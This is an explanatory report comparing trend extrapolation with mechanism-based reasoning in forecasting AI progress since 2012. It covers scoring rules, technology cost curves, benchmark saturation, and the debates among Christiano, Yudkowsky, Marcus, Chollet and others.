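# Trend extrapolation and mechanism-based judgment in AI forecasting since 2012: how each has fared

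## Two ways to forecast AI, and how forecasts are scored

AI forecasting means predicting what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, how well they will do it and by what date. Researchers, companies, governments and hobbyists all make such forecasts, and since deep learning took off in 2012 they have mostly used one of two methods. In trend extrapolation, forecasters fit a curve to the past values of something people have measured for years, such as a test score, and extend it. In mechanism-based judgment, they reason from how the systems work, considering what a given design can learn, what it cannot compute and which obstacle engineers are likely to remove next. The two methods often give different answers, and enough of the forecast dates have now passed to compare how well each did on different kinds of question.

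Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, researchers on the risks of advanced AI, had been arguing over whether progress would come smoothly or in jumps. In 2022 they each estimated the probability that an AI system would be capable of gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for secondary-school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put it below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Neither thought gold likely, but the difference was large enough for Christiano to set down beforehand, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), how much credit each of them should gain or lose depending on the outcome.

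### What changed in 2012

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the ImageNet contest for recognising photographs by a wide margin with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers, example by example, to improve the outputs. Deep learning means training networks with many layers. The idea was decades old, but large collections of labelled data and cheap graphics processors had made it practical, and within a few years most of the field had switched to it.

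The switch gave forecasters something to measure, because researchers now worked within one family of methods and reported results on shared benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems for comparing systems. The state of the art is the best published score on a benchmark at a given date. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from school to postgraduate level, the language model GPT-3 scored about 44% in 2020, and several models had passed 86% by 2024, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field. Human experts score around 90%. MMLU is therefore close to saturation, the point at which the best systems score too near the maximum for the test to tell them apart.

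Forecasters also follow training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For years, most of the compute for language models went into pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text. In 2024 companies began to sell reasoning models, which go through a further stage of reinforcement learning (training by reward for correct answers) and learn to write a long chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before answering. Because a new stage of training can raise scores without any change in pretraining, a curve that relates scores to pretraining compute alone may miss the improvement.

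### Sorting a forecast

In this report, trend extrapolation means forecasting by fitting a curve to past values of a measured quantity and extending it. Mechanism-informed judgment means forecasting from an argument about how AI systems work. A decomposed forecast uses both methods. The forecaster lists the expected sources of improvement, estimates how much each will contribute, and adds up the estimates.

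A forecast can come from a fit to past data or from a claim about how the systems work. One way to tell which is to consider what would have changed the forecaster's mind. Someone who extends a line through ten years of scores would change the forecast if the scores were different. Someone who believes that text prediction cannot produce multi-step planning would change it after learning something new about what text prediction produces, and might not care about the scores.

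The rule applies regardless of how optimistic a forecast is or which school the forecaster belongs to. An extrapolated trend can be flat, and a mechanism argument can be optimistic, such as the claim that ordinary text contains enough structure for a large enough network to learn general intelligence from it. Christiano is known for expecting gradual progress, but his Olympiad forecast was mostly mechanism-informed judgment. He settled on his number after looking up past problems and medal thresholds, and he argued for it by asking which types of problem a machine could solve by brute force. He thought geometry and three-variable inequalities were hard for people and easy for machines.

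The more familiar labels, "outside view" and "inside view", don't separate forecasting methods clearly. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, lists what people in the AI-risk community had called by each name. "Outside view" originally meant reference class forecasting, which means looking up how often similar events happened in similar situations. By 2021 people also used it for trend lines, deference to expert surveys and the feeling that a claim sounds like science fiction. Kokotajlo guessed that only about a fifth of uses still involved a reference class, and he objected that the good record of reference classes was giving other methods credibility they had not earned.

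One item, Ajeya Cotra's model of when transformative AI might arrive, was on both of his lists. Her estimate of how much training compute such a system would need, based partly on comparison with the human brain, is a claim about mechanism. She then extended trends in hardware prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency to find when that much compute would become affordable. An error in either step would change the forecast date.

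Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, combined the methods differently. As he recounts in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he forecast the state of the art on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, partly from the overall trend and partly by roughly estimating the gain in percentage points from particular improvements, such as larger models and more fine-tuning on mathematical text. This is a decomposed forecast in the sense above. Anyone checking it later can score each item as well as the total, and so can see whether the total was right only by luck, because wrong estimates happened to add up to the correct number.

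Many forecasts come with no reasoning. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, lists trend extrapolation as the most common statistical technique and interviews and surveys as the most common ways of eliciting judgment. But a survey respondent who writes "2040" may have extended a trend line, reasoned about architectures or copied a colleague. Without the reason, there is no way to apply the rule to the answer, so it should stay unsorted.

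### The older argument in psychology

Psychologists were comparing formulas with expert judgment long before anyone forecast deep learning. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that tested "clinical" prediction, in which a professional weighs a case informally, against "statistical" prediction, in which an equation or table combines the facts. The studies covered outcomes such as parole violations, college grades and recovery from mental illness. The statistical method did as well or better in essentially every study. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes a typical case from 1943, in which counsellors predicted freshmen's grades after reading their files and interviewing them. An equation using only an aptitude score and the high-school record was as accurate as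 the counsellors for women and more accurate for men.

Grove's later meta-analysis covered 136 studies. Grove and Meehl reported in 1996 that 64 favoured the formula, 64 found the two about equal and 8 favoured the clinician, even though the clinicians usually had more information. The full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), found that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average and substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on how they were analysed. Other reviewers have found a smaller gap. One meta-analysis cited in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* found a consistent but slight advantage of 0.12 standard deviations.

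Meehl supplied the best-known exception. If an equation gives Professor X an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but you learn that he broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast, you should ignore the equation. Clinicians seized on this example, since every expert can think of a special fact that a formula leaves out. Grove and Meehl replied that clinician and formula score the same where they agree, so if clinicians were right more often than not when they overrode the formula, they would score better overall, and the studies show that they do not. The broken leg works as an exception because anyone can verify the cast and nobody disputes its effect on mobility, but neither is true of most special facts.

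This is probably the most useful idea the psychological literature offers here, because anyone who argues that deep learning is about to hit a limit, or about to leap, is claiming to have spotted a broken leg. We can then ask how certain the fact is and how closely it is linked to the outcome.

The rest carries over less well to AI forecasting. Grove and Meehl compared informal and rule-based ways of combining facts, so they would class a formula that includes assumptions about architecture as mechanical, though it would count as mechanism-informed here. Their equations also applied to new cases of a familiar kind, such as the next parolee or freshman, whereas extending a curve of AI performance means going beyond the range of the data. A closer precedent may be a long-term study, cited in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017), in which political experts predicted worse than crude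 statistical extrapolation.

### Scoring

For yes-or-no questions the usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract it from the stated probability, square the difference and average over all the questions. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. (Some authors sum over both outcomes, which doubles every figure.)

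On the Olympiad question, Christiano's forecast can be treated as exactly 8% and Yudkowsky's as exactly 16%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. If that counts as a yes, Christiano scores (0.08 − 1)² = 0.846 and Yudkowsky (0.16 − 1)² = 0.706, both worse than a 50% forecast would have scored. Had no system reached that level, the scores would have been 0.006 and 0.026, in Christiano's favour. Christiano instead compared the forecasts as a ratio. Because 16% is twice 8%, a gold should double Yudkowsky's weight relative to Christiano's, while no gold should raise Christiano's relative weight by a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. He added that neither of them had thought carefully about the question, and that onlookers could reasonably change their minds very little.

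Forecasters get the best expected Brier score, which is the lowest, by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and states q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on q, and it is smallest when q equals p.

For a quantity, such as a benchmark score, a forecaster can give a full probability distribution. The outcome's percentile is the share of probability the forecaster had placed below it. In Steinhardt's forecasts for June 2023, the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile and the MMLU result at the 66th. His median was slightly too high for MATH and somewhat too low for MMLU, and neither result should have surprised him. Over many forecasts, a well-calibrated forecaster's percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100. If they cluster in the nineties, the forecaster keeps underestimating.

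A middling percentile doesn't prove that the forecaster knew anything, though. The MATH result was 69.6%, so someone who knew nothing and spread the probability evenly from 0 to 100% would have seen it land at about the 70th percentile, which looks respectable. The width of the distribution therefore matters too.

Interval coverage is a cruder version of the same idea. If a forecaster gives ten 90% intervals, about nine should contain the truth. If the intervals were the right width and the forecasts independent, seven or fewer would contain it only about 7% of the time, so that result would be reason to suspect the intervals were too narrow. Steinhardt thinks novices usually underestimate how wide a 95% interval has to be. But AI forecasts are seldom independent. One strong model can raise the state of the art on several benchmarks in a day, so five misses may come from a single mistake.

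### What a forecaster should beat

A forecaster's score means little until it is compared with the score of a simple baseline. The simplest baseline is the no-change forecast, which assumes that a quantity will stay at its present value. The next simplest is a trend line. Skill is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's error to the baseline's error, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the baseline.

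A forecast's measured skill can depend heavily on the baseline. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a survey about progress during 2025 in which the median forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 88%. The outcome was 80.9%, so the forecast missed by 7.1 points. The best score at the time of the forecast was 55%, and predicting no change from that score would have missed by 25.9 points, which gives the forecasters a skill of 0.73. But OpenAI's o3 model then raised the best score to 71.7%. Predicting no change from that score would have missed by only 9.2 points, which lowers the forecasters' skill to 0.23.

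These baselines are harder to beat than they sound. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 domain experts and superforecasters (generalists with a proven record on short-range questions), and 38 of its questions have resolved. Individual forecasters did not beat a forecast of no change or a simple trend line. The group's median forecast was much better than those of individual members, but there is only weak evidence that it beat the no-change forecast and none that it beat the trend line. The baselines probably did well mainly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. The questions covered energy and weapons as well as AI, and a no-change forecast is much less accurate for an AI benchmark when scores are rising quickly.

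### Hazards in checking the record

The forecasts that people remember are a biased sample. Grove and Meehl quote the economist Stanley Jevons: "men mark where they hit, and not where they miss". Public commentators also choose which questions to answer. Grove and Meehl excluded studies in which clinicians could reserve judgment while the formula had to predict for everyone, because skipping the hard cases makes a forecaster look more accurate. Nobody can impose that rule on essays and interviews. After the first year of his project, Steinhardt believed, based on hallway conversations, that AI experts had underestimated progress even more than the forecasters he had hired. A year later, when he compared formal numerical forecasts, the experts did better than the generalists. He attributed the reversal partly to effort and partly to selection, because experts who bother to register a forecast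 are more likely to be right.

Many claims about AI have no date, which biases the record against sceptics. If one person says neural networks will never do X and another says they eventually will, the disagreement can only resolve in favour of the second. A tally of resolved claims will therefore make the sceptics seem to lose every time, whatever the merits of their arguments. Setting a date does not always help. Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for events that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely and Christiano did not, and found no clean case that would resolve in time. One candidate was four consecutive years of economic growth above 10% before 2045, to which Christiano gave a 25% chance. He conceded that Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet before 2045 unless the world ended first.

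Words also change meaning between the forecast and the outcome, "scaling" most of all. Steinhardt found that in an earlier analysis he had estimated the gain from a larger model with training data held constant, although in practice developers increase both, and he had to add a correction of 2 points. Since reasoning models arrived, the word may also cover more reinforcement learning or longer chains of thought when the model answers. Someone who predicted in 2022 that "scaling" would stall might be right about pretraining but wrong about the other methods the word now covers.

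Benchmark scores may partly measure memory, because test questions and their answers often sit on the public internet, where developers gather training text. Steinhardt's forecasting questions barred systems that had trained on the test set, and he excluded a method worth about 10% on MATH because its developers had used training data that the rules did not allow. Scores also depend on whether a model can use tools. Soon after his closing date, a reader pointed out that GPT-4 had reached 84.3% on MATH with a code interpreter, against the 69.6% he had counted. The rules, set in early 2022, assumed no calculator because a program can try a thousand candidate answers and keep the one that works.

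## The case for extrapolating trends

Forecasters who extend trends claim that a line through past data has often predicted well without knowledge of what engineers would invent next. The longest record for testing this claim comes from outside AI, because companies and governments have tracked production costs for decades.

### Cost curves for other technologies

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six formulas from the literature on yearly unit costs and production figures for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, over spans of 10 to 39 years. One formula generalises Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, into the claim that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, which comes from a 1936 study of aircraft, cost falls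 by the same percentage each time the total ever made doubles. The paper used hindcasting, also called back-testing, in which each formula was fitted to a technology's data before a chosen date and its forecast was compared with what happened afterwards.

Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The square root of the logarithmic error (the gap between forecast and actual cost on a logarithmic scale) grew by about 0.025 a year. The technologies differed from one another about ten times as much as the formulas did, so the choice of technology mattered far more than the choice of formula. The two leading laws are nearly equivalent here because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that they usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts, so agreement between them adds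 little confirmation.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong a trend line should be at each distance. Let y be the logarithm of a technology's cost. In their model,

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t),

where μ, the drift, is the average yearly change and n is a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation K. This is a random walk with drift. A bad year shifts every later value, and nothing pulls the cost back to the old line.

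A forecaster who estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead will miss because new shocks accumulate and because any error in the estimated drift is multiplied by τ. The expected squared error, in units of K², is (τ + τ²/m) × (m − 1)/(m − 3), where K is the estimated standard deviation of the yearly changes and the last factor corrects for K being an estimate. The two sources of error are equal when τ = m. At shorter horizons the error band widens roughly with the square root of time, and at much longer horizons it widens in proportion to time.

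Farmer and Lafond tested a formula for forecast errors on 53 technologies, making several thousand hindcasts from five yearly changes each. The errors grew with the forecast horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The model matched the data only after they let shocks persist, so that unusually fast progress in one year tends to continue into the next.

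The correction makes a large difference to their forecast for solar modules. A module cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and the price had been falling by about 10% a year, with a K of 0.15. Their parameters imply a price of about $0.15 in 2030, with a 95% band from about 2 cents to about $1.20. They estimated a roughly 5% chance that the price would be no lower in 2030 than in 2013, compared with about 1% if shocks are assumed to be independent.

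But Farmer and Lafond's test probably understates how often a promising trend stalls. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. They chose which to drop using the full series, which forecasters at the earlier dates would not have had. They also found that technologies that improve faster have noisier trends. The cost of DNA sequencing fell fastest, and its yearly change varied by about as much as the average change. If AI measures follow the same pattern, forecasts that extend them should have wide uncertainty bands.

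### Models against experts

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared trend formulas with expert elicitation, a structured survey in which specialists give ranges for a future cost. They checked forecasts made in various past years against actual 2019 costs. The six technologies, according to CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, were nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolysis cell for making hydrogen. The formulas' ranges, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the formulas' medians were closer for five of the six technologies.

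Both methods were too pessimistic, with median forecasts above the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think new policies and markets changed the whole energy sector in ways that past data did not reflect and experts did not anticipate. In *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, they warn against concluding that models beat experts in general. No forecast reached more than ten years ahead, and the costs of energy technologies tend to move together, so five out of six is weaker evidence than it would be for unrelated technologies.

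Expert forecasts of technology costs have also been wrong in both directions. Wiser, Rand and colleagues surveyed wind specialists in 2020, after costs had fallen far faster than a 2015 survey predicted, and the new answers implied future costs 50% below the earlier ones. Farmer and Lafond mention that forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Savage, Davis and colleagues note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (2021) that experts' ranges are often much too narrow. A forecaster who extrapolates a trend can at least use the trend line's past errors to decide how wide the range should be.

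### Why many inventions might add up to a smooth line

Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts did not account for why each technology's costs rose or fell in a given year, yet the long-run trends held well enough to be useful. The usual explanation is that progress on a broad measure is the sum of many improvements. Cutting a cost by a given percentage always subtracts the same amount from its logarithm, so improvements add on a logarithmic scale.

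Suppose a year's progress is the sum of n independent improvements, each with an average size a and a standard deviation s. The total averages na and has a standard deviation of s√n, so its relative variation is s/(a√n). If s equals a, the total varies by 50% from year to year with four improvements and by 10% with a hundred. A forecaster doesn't need to know which improvements engineers will find, only to expect that they will keep finding them at about the same rate.

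The argument fails if one improvement is much bigger than the rest, or if improvements come in clusters. Cost data are less smooth than the argument implies. Given the average rate at which solar prices fall and how much they vary from year to year, the price should rise in about one year in four. Shocks also persist, so improvements are not independent. The trend is much easier to see over a decade than over a year or two.

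The economist Robin Hanson applied a similar view to AI in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, which Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts. He expected an AI revolution to resemble the agricultural and industrial revolutions, in which each invention gave people a starting point for the next, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways.

Christiano argued from incentives in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. His central claim is that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI system, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, because a slower, costlier or less reliable version is usually easier to make. If many well-funded groups want the same thing, they will make each intermediate gain as soon as it becomes affordable, leaving no huge gain for any one group to find. MIRI (2021), the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded,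 published a transcript of Yudkowsky responding to the essay live, followed by a conversation between him and Christiano.

The main question is whether the intermediate versions are useful. If a design is nearly useless until its last component is in place, people can work on it for years without producing a smooth curve. Yudkowsky thinks general intelligence could be like that. Christiano's argument is also stronger for quantities that many people are trying to improve than for ones that few people care about.

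### Computation as the thing to extend

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) gives a reason to expect that the falling cost of computation is the most important trend in AI. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have beaten methods that build in human knowledge by a large margin. Researchers tend to work as if their computing power will stay fixed, in which case adding their own knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. But far more computation becomes available in slightly more time than a typical project takes. The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game.

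Sutton makes a claim about how AI systems improve, so his argument is mechanism-informed by the definitions above. A forecaster who accepts it would know which quantity to extend and would discount clever ideas that suit only one domain. But Sutton gives no rate of progress or dates.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, supplied both in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He counted orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He estimated that training compute for leading models was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, and that better algorithms, which achieve the same result with less computation, were adding about another half. Over four years, that adds up to four orders of magnitude, equivalent to 10,000 times as much computation. He added a separate gain from what he called "unhobbling", changes such as chain of thought and access to tools that let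 a model use abilities it already has.

He then looked back at the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he compared to the difference between a preschooler and a bright secondary-school student, and argued that a similar increase in effective computation should bring a similar step by 2027. This forecast is decomposed into parts that rest on different kinds of evidence. The computation figure is an ordinary extrapolation. The unhobbling gain has no agreed unit, so nobody can fit a line to it. The comparison with schoolchildren is a judgment about how much capability the added orders of magnitude produce, so someone could accept every trend in the essay and still doubt the conclusion.

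### How to extend a line

A forecaster first chooses a quantity, which should mean the same thing throughout the series. Farmer and Lafond give television sets as a bad example, because their price doesn't reflect large gains in quality. AI benchmarks meet this condition, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that leading ones often saturate within two years of release, which may be before a forecaster has enough data points to fit a trend.

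The forecaster must next decide how to transform the numbers. Forecasters usually plot costs on a logarithmic scale, where a constant percentage fall is a straight line. Test scores are harder because they can't exceed 100%. Suppose the best score rises from 50% to 70% in a year. A straight line through the scores predicts 90% next year and an impossible 110% the year after. A straight line through the logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1 − p)), predicts about 84% and 93%. Choosing between the two methods means guessing how hard the last questions on the test are.

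Forecasters also have to choose how much past data to use. Farmer and Lafond's errors shrank as they went from using 4 yearly changes to 16, so old data were still helpful for forecasting costs. Old data may be less helpful after a change in the underlying process. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of the cost of reaching orbit, bases its central projection on growth in launched payload since 2010, because a statistical test suggested that progress sped up around then. In that projection, the cost per kilogram falls from about $3,800 today to $300 in 2040. Its other scenarios use 10 and 30 years of data. AI forecasters similarly have to decide whether results from before 2012 belong to the same process as later ones.

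Fitting a trend line also involves choosing where the forecast starts. Nagy and colleagues fitted a regression through all the points. Solar costs had risen above the long-run line in the years before 2009, so their forecast drops sharply back to the line in its first year. A random walk starts from the latest value and treats the rise as permanent. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially over short horizons. For an AI benchmark, the choice would depend on whether one exceptional model has shifted the whole trend or is only temporarily ahead of it.

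A forecaster who extrapolates a trend assumes that whatever drove it will continue. Wright's law makes this assumption explicit, because a forecaster who uses it must also predict production. A forecaster who extends a trend in AI scores makes similar assumptions about spending and chips without having to state them.

The last step is to set the error band. Farmer and Lafond's basic formula gives a typical error of about 4.5K five years ahead when only five yearly changes are available, against 2.5K with 33. Few AI series are long enough to estimate K reliably. Forecasters also tend to base the band on how far past points scatter around the fitted line, and several studies that Farmer and Lafond cite found that this makes bands too narrow.

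### Who chooses the line?

The main objection to extrapolating trends is that someone must choose which trend to extend, and after the fact one can nearly always find a smooth one. In November 2021 Yudkowsky thought that EfficientZero, a program that had reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play, flatly contradicted Christiano's view if the report was true. But whether it broke a trend depends on which earlier programs one counts and on what one plots, such as the score after a fixed amount of play or the amount of play needed to reach a fixed score. Cost forecasters have the same problem. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of hydrogen equipment, shows that several defensible models can give materially different projections even when they assume the same rate of learning.

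Defenders of extrapolation can reply that a forecaster can fix the choice of trend in advance and back-test it. Back-testing does catch bad choices. One of the six formulas that Nagy and colleagues tried, which combined Moore's and Wright's laws, fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. A pundit's intuition about which obstacle matters rarely gets a test like that.

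Back-testing helps less in AI, where a series may have only three or four points and almost any line will pass. Someone who tries twenty lines and keeps the one with the best history has still overfitted. One way to handle a short series is to borrow a rate from older cases. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes work by Sievert and colleagues (2024), who asked experts to rate how complex a technology's components were and how much customisation they needed, rather than to estimate its cost. They then matched the ratings to rates of cost decline from past technologies. For concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar panels, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. A forecaster could do something similar for a new AI benchmark by asking experts which older benchmarks it resembles, but the forecast would then depend on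 the experts' understanding of how the systems work.

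## The case for reasoning from how the systems work

Forecasters who reason from mechanisms agree with defenders of trend lines that a trend lasts only as long as its causes do. They also claim that only someone who understands the causes can tell when the trend will end. A well-known example from economics is the Phillips curve, the past tendency of unemployment to fall when inflation rose. In the 1960s many economists thought governments could rely on it. Edmund Phelps in 1967 and Milton Friedman in 1968 argued that it held only while people failed to expect the inflation, and that it would break down if governments tried to exploit it. In the 1970s inflation and unemployment rose together, which economists could not have predicted by fitting the earlier data more carefully.

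People have reasoned from how AI systems work to predict limits, to predict sudden acceleration and to estimate next year's gains item by item. Others have used the same kind of reasoning to argue that nobody can forecast far ahead.

### Fitting data and going beyond it

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, has argued since 2012 that deep learning is useful but insufficient. His 2012 *New Yorker* article, *Is “Deep Learning” a Revolution in Artificial Intelligence?*, described deep learning as just one element in the most powerful systems of the day, such as IBM's quiz-playing Watson. Marcus wrote that "a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon", a line he quoted again in a 2023 talk. The metaphor implies that a method can improve steadily for years and still be unable to reach its goal.

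Marcus's *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), which reviews the field's first five years of success, gives the argument in full. A network learns from examples to map inputs to outputs. Marcus concedes that with infinite data and computing power there might be little need for any other technique. Since data are finite, a network must generalise, either by interpolating between the examples it has seen or by extrapolating beyond the space they cover. He argues that networks interpolate well but extrapolate badly, and that language, planning and common sense constantly present new combinations of familiar parts, which often lie outside that space. If he is right on both points, more data will improve performance on familiar cases much more than on unfamiliar ones.

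His clearest evidence came from experiments he ran in 1997 on small networks. He trained them to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers. The networks then copied some even numbers they had not seen, such as 6 and 14, but failed on every odd number, even when he added units and layers. Given 15, they output 14. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so no training example had required the last output unit to switch on.

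By 2018 others had found similar weaknesses in larger systems. Robin Jia and Percy Liang inserted distracting sentences into reading-comprehension passages, and the average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni found that recurrent networks, then a standard design for language, generalised well to test items close to the training items but failed badly when the networks had to recombine parts systematically.

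The weak point in this argument is the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ possible ten-word strings, so no training set contains more than a tiny fraction of the sentences people might write. A model that copes with new sentences must therefore be recombining parts to some extent. The dispute is then over how far it can recombine them, which could change with the model's size and training. Marcus considered artificially widening the range of training examples, but he thought this more useful for images than for language.

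His position has changed little. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* he reread an article he had written in 2022 and said he would raise the same concerns. In 2025 he was still arguing that the field should combine networks with symbolic methods, in which programs manipulate explicit rules and variables. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) restates the case more carefully. It argues that networks can reason systematically, but only with added techniques, because nothing in the architecture makes such reasoning necessary. As evidence, it cites the trouble large networks have had with ARC, a set of puzzles by François Chollet.

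### From a test score to an ability

Chollet, who designed the puzzles while working at Google, objected to inferring general ability from a high score. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can reach any level of skill at a known task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A person who plays chess well must be good at learning, because nobody is born knowing the game, but a chess program's skill is mainly evidence of its programmers' intelligence. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a learner acquires new skills, given the knowledge and experience it already has.

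He also grades generalisation by how unfamiliar the new situation is. Local generalisation means handling new examples of a known task, such as telling cats from dogs in new photographs. Broad generalisation means handling unforeseen situations across a family of related tasks, such as driving anywhere. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new kinds of task. In 2019 he thought that machine learning had reached only the local kind, and that arguably no system had reached the broad kind.

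On this view, scores on known tests should keep rising for as long as developers pay for them, so a trend line could forecast scores correctly every year even if they don't reflect progress towards general intelligence. Chollet built ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, to avoid this problem. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a rule that the solver must work out, and developers should not be able to prepare for the particular rules.

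Leading models now score highly on the first version, so difficulty with that version no longer supports the argument. Chollet and his colleagues have since released harder versions. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey from March 2026, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by more than a factor of 1,000, which is a large difference in intelligence by Chollet's definition. The survey also concludes that high scores require program synthesis (searching for a short program that solves the puzzle) and adjustments made during the test, because the best systems combined the two. But this doesn't show that other systems couldn't score as well without them. In 2025 Chollet co-founded a company, Ndea, to combine deep learning with program synthesis.

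### Gradual causes, abrupt results

Yudkowsky is as suspicious of smooth curves as Marcus is, but he argues in the opposite direction. In the 2021 transcript that MIRI published, he grants that the technology behind an advanced AI system will have precursors, but denies that the precursors must have proportionate effects. One of his examples is the first nuclear reactor. A reactor's behavior depends on its multiplication factor, the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the previous one. At 0.999, a burst of neutrons shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its size after 10,000 generations. At 1.001, it grows about 22,000-fold. A 0.2% increase in the multiplication factor therefore makes the final burst nearly 500 million times larger.

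He also compares people with chimpanzees, which by his estimate have at least 95% of the human brain design but less than 10% of the human effect on the environment. Christiano's essay answered that evolution was not selecting for usefulness, whereas AI developers will try to make each version as useful as they can, so useful intermediate versions should appear. Yudkowsky replied that evolution had stumbled on a small change that produced very wide abilities, so such changes exist for developers to find.

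Christiano expected that when AI overtook people at improving AI, it would be only about as fast as they were, so the pace of progress would be similar just before and just after. When he asked whether one could measure the speed of AI progress, Yudkowsky answered, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" Christiano suggested measuring how quickly the computation needed for a fixed task falls. Yudkowsky thought this was worth measuring but not obviously relevant to anything important.

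I find it hard to see what evidence before the event would settle this.

Yudkowsky expected world economic output to stay on trend until the world ended abruptly, and he said his more confident statements were about a later stage of AI. Before then, his forecast looks much like a trend extrapolation, so several years of on-trend growth are only weak evidence against his view. In a 2025 book, he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued that the outcome of building superhuman AI is much easier to predict than when it will happen.

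### Adding up the expected gains

Steinhardt reasoned from mechanisms to make forecasts that anyone could check within a year. *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* describes a one-hour exercise in which he and his research group brainstormed considerations, looked up relevant facts, made initial forecasts, discussed them and revised them. According to *AI forecasting two years in*, the results for both of his forecasts fell within the range he expected.

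Suppose a forecaster expects gains of 8 points from a larger model, 5 from better training data and 4 from a better way of choosing among answers, with standard deviations of 4, 3 and 3. The expected total is 17 points. Its standard deviation is √(16 + 9 + 9), or about 5.8, if the errors are independent, but it can be as large as 10 if all the estimates are wrong in the same direction because the forecaster is generally too cautious.

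Adding the gains also assumes that they don't overlap. Better data and better answer selection might fix the same arithmetic slips, in which case the sum counts that gain twice. The list also includes only the improvements the forecaster has thought of. A forecaster can add an item for surprises, but the natural way to estimate its size is from how much past surprises contributed, which is trend extrapolation.

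### Doubts about both methods

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, distrust long-range AI forecasts, whether based on trends or on mechanisms. Their essay *AI Scaling Myths*, excerpted in *Problems with so-called AI scaling laws* (2024), calls the apparent predictability of scaling "a misunderstanding of what research has shown". A scaling law is a fitted formula relating a model's error to its size, training data and training compute. Fortune (2025) traces much of the enthusiasm for scaling to a 2020 OpenAI paper that reported such formulas, some of which held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

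Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the formulas fit well. But the formulas describe a model's error in predicting the next word, while users care about abilities such as writing working code. No comparable formula relates a model's size to the appearance of new abilities. They suspected that language models mostly learn tasks represented in their training data, so more data would stop helping once it contained no new tasks. Companies were also running short of good text. YouTube has about 150 billion minutes of video, but Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that its usable speech came to much less than the 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) that Meta had already used to train Llama 3.

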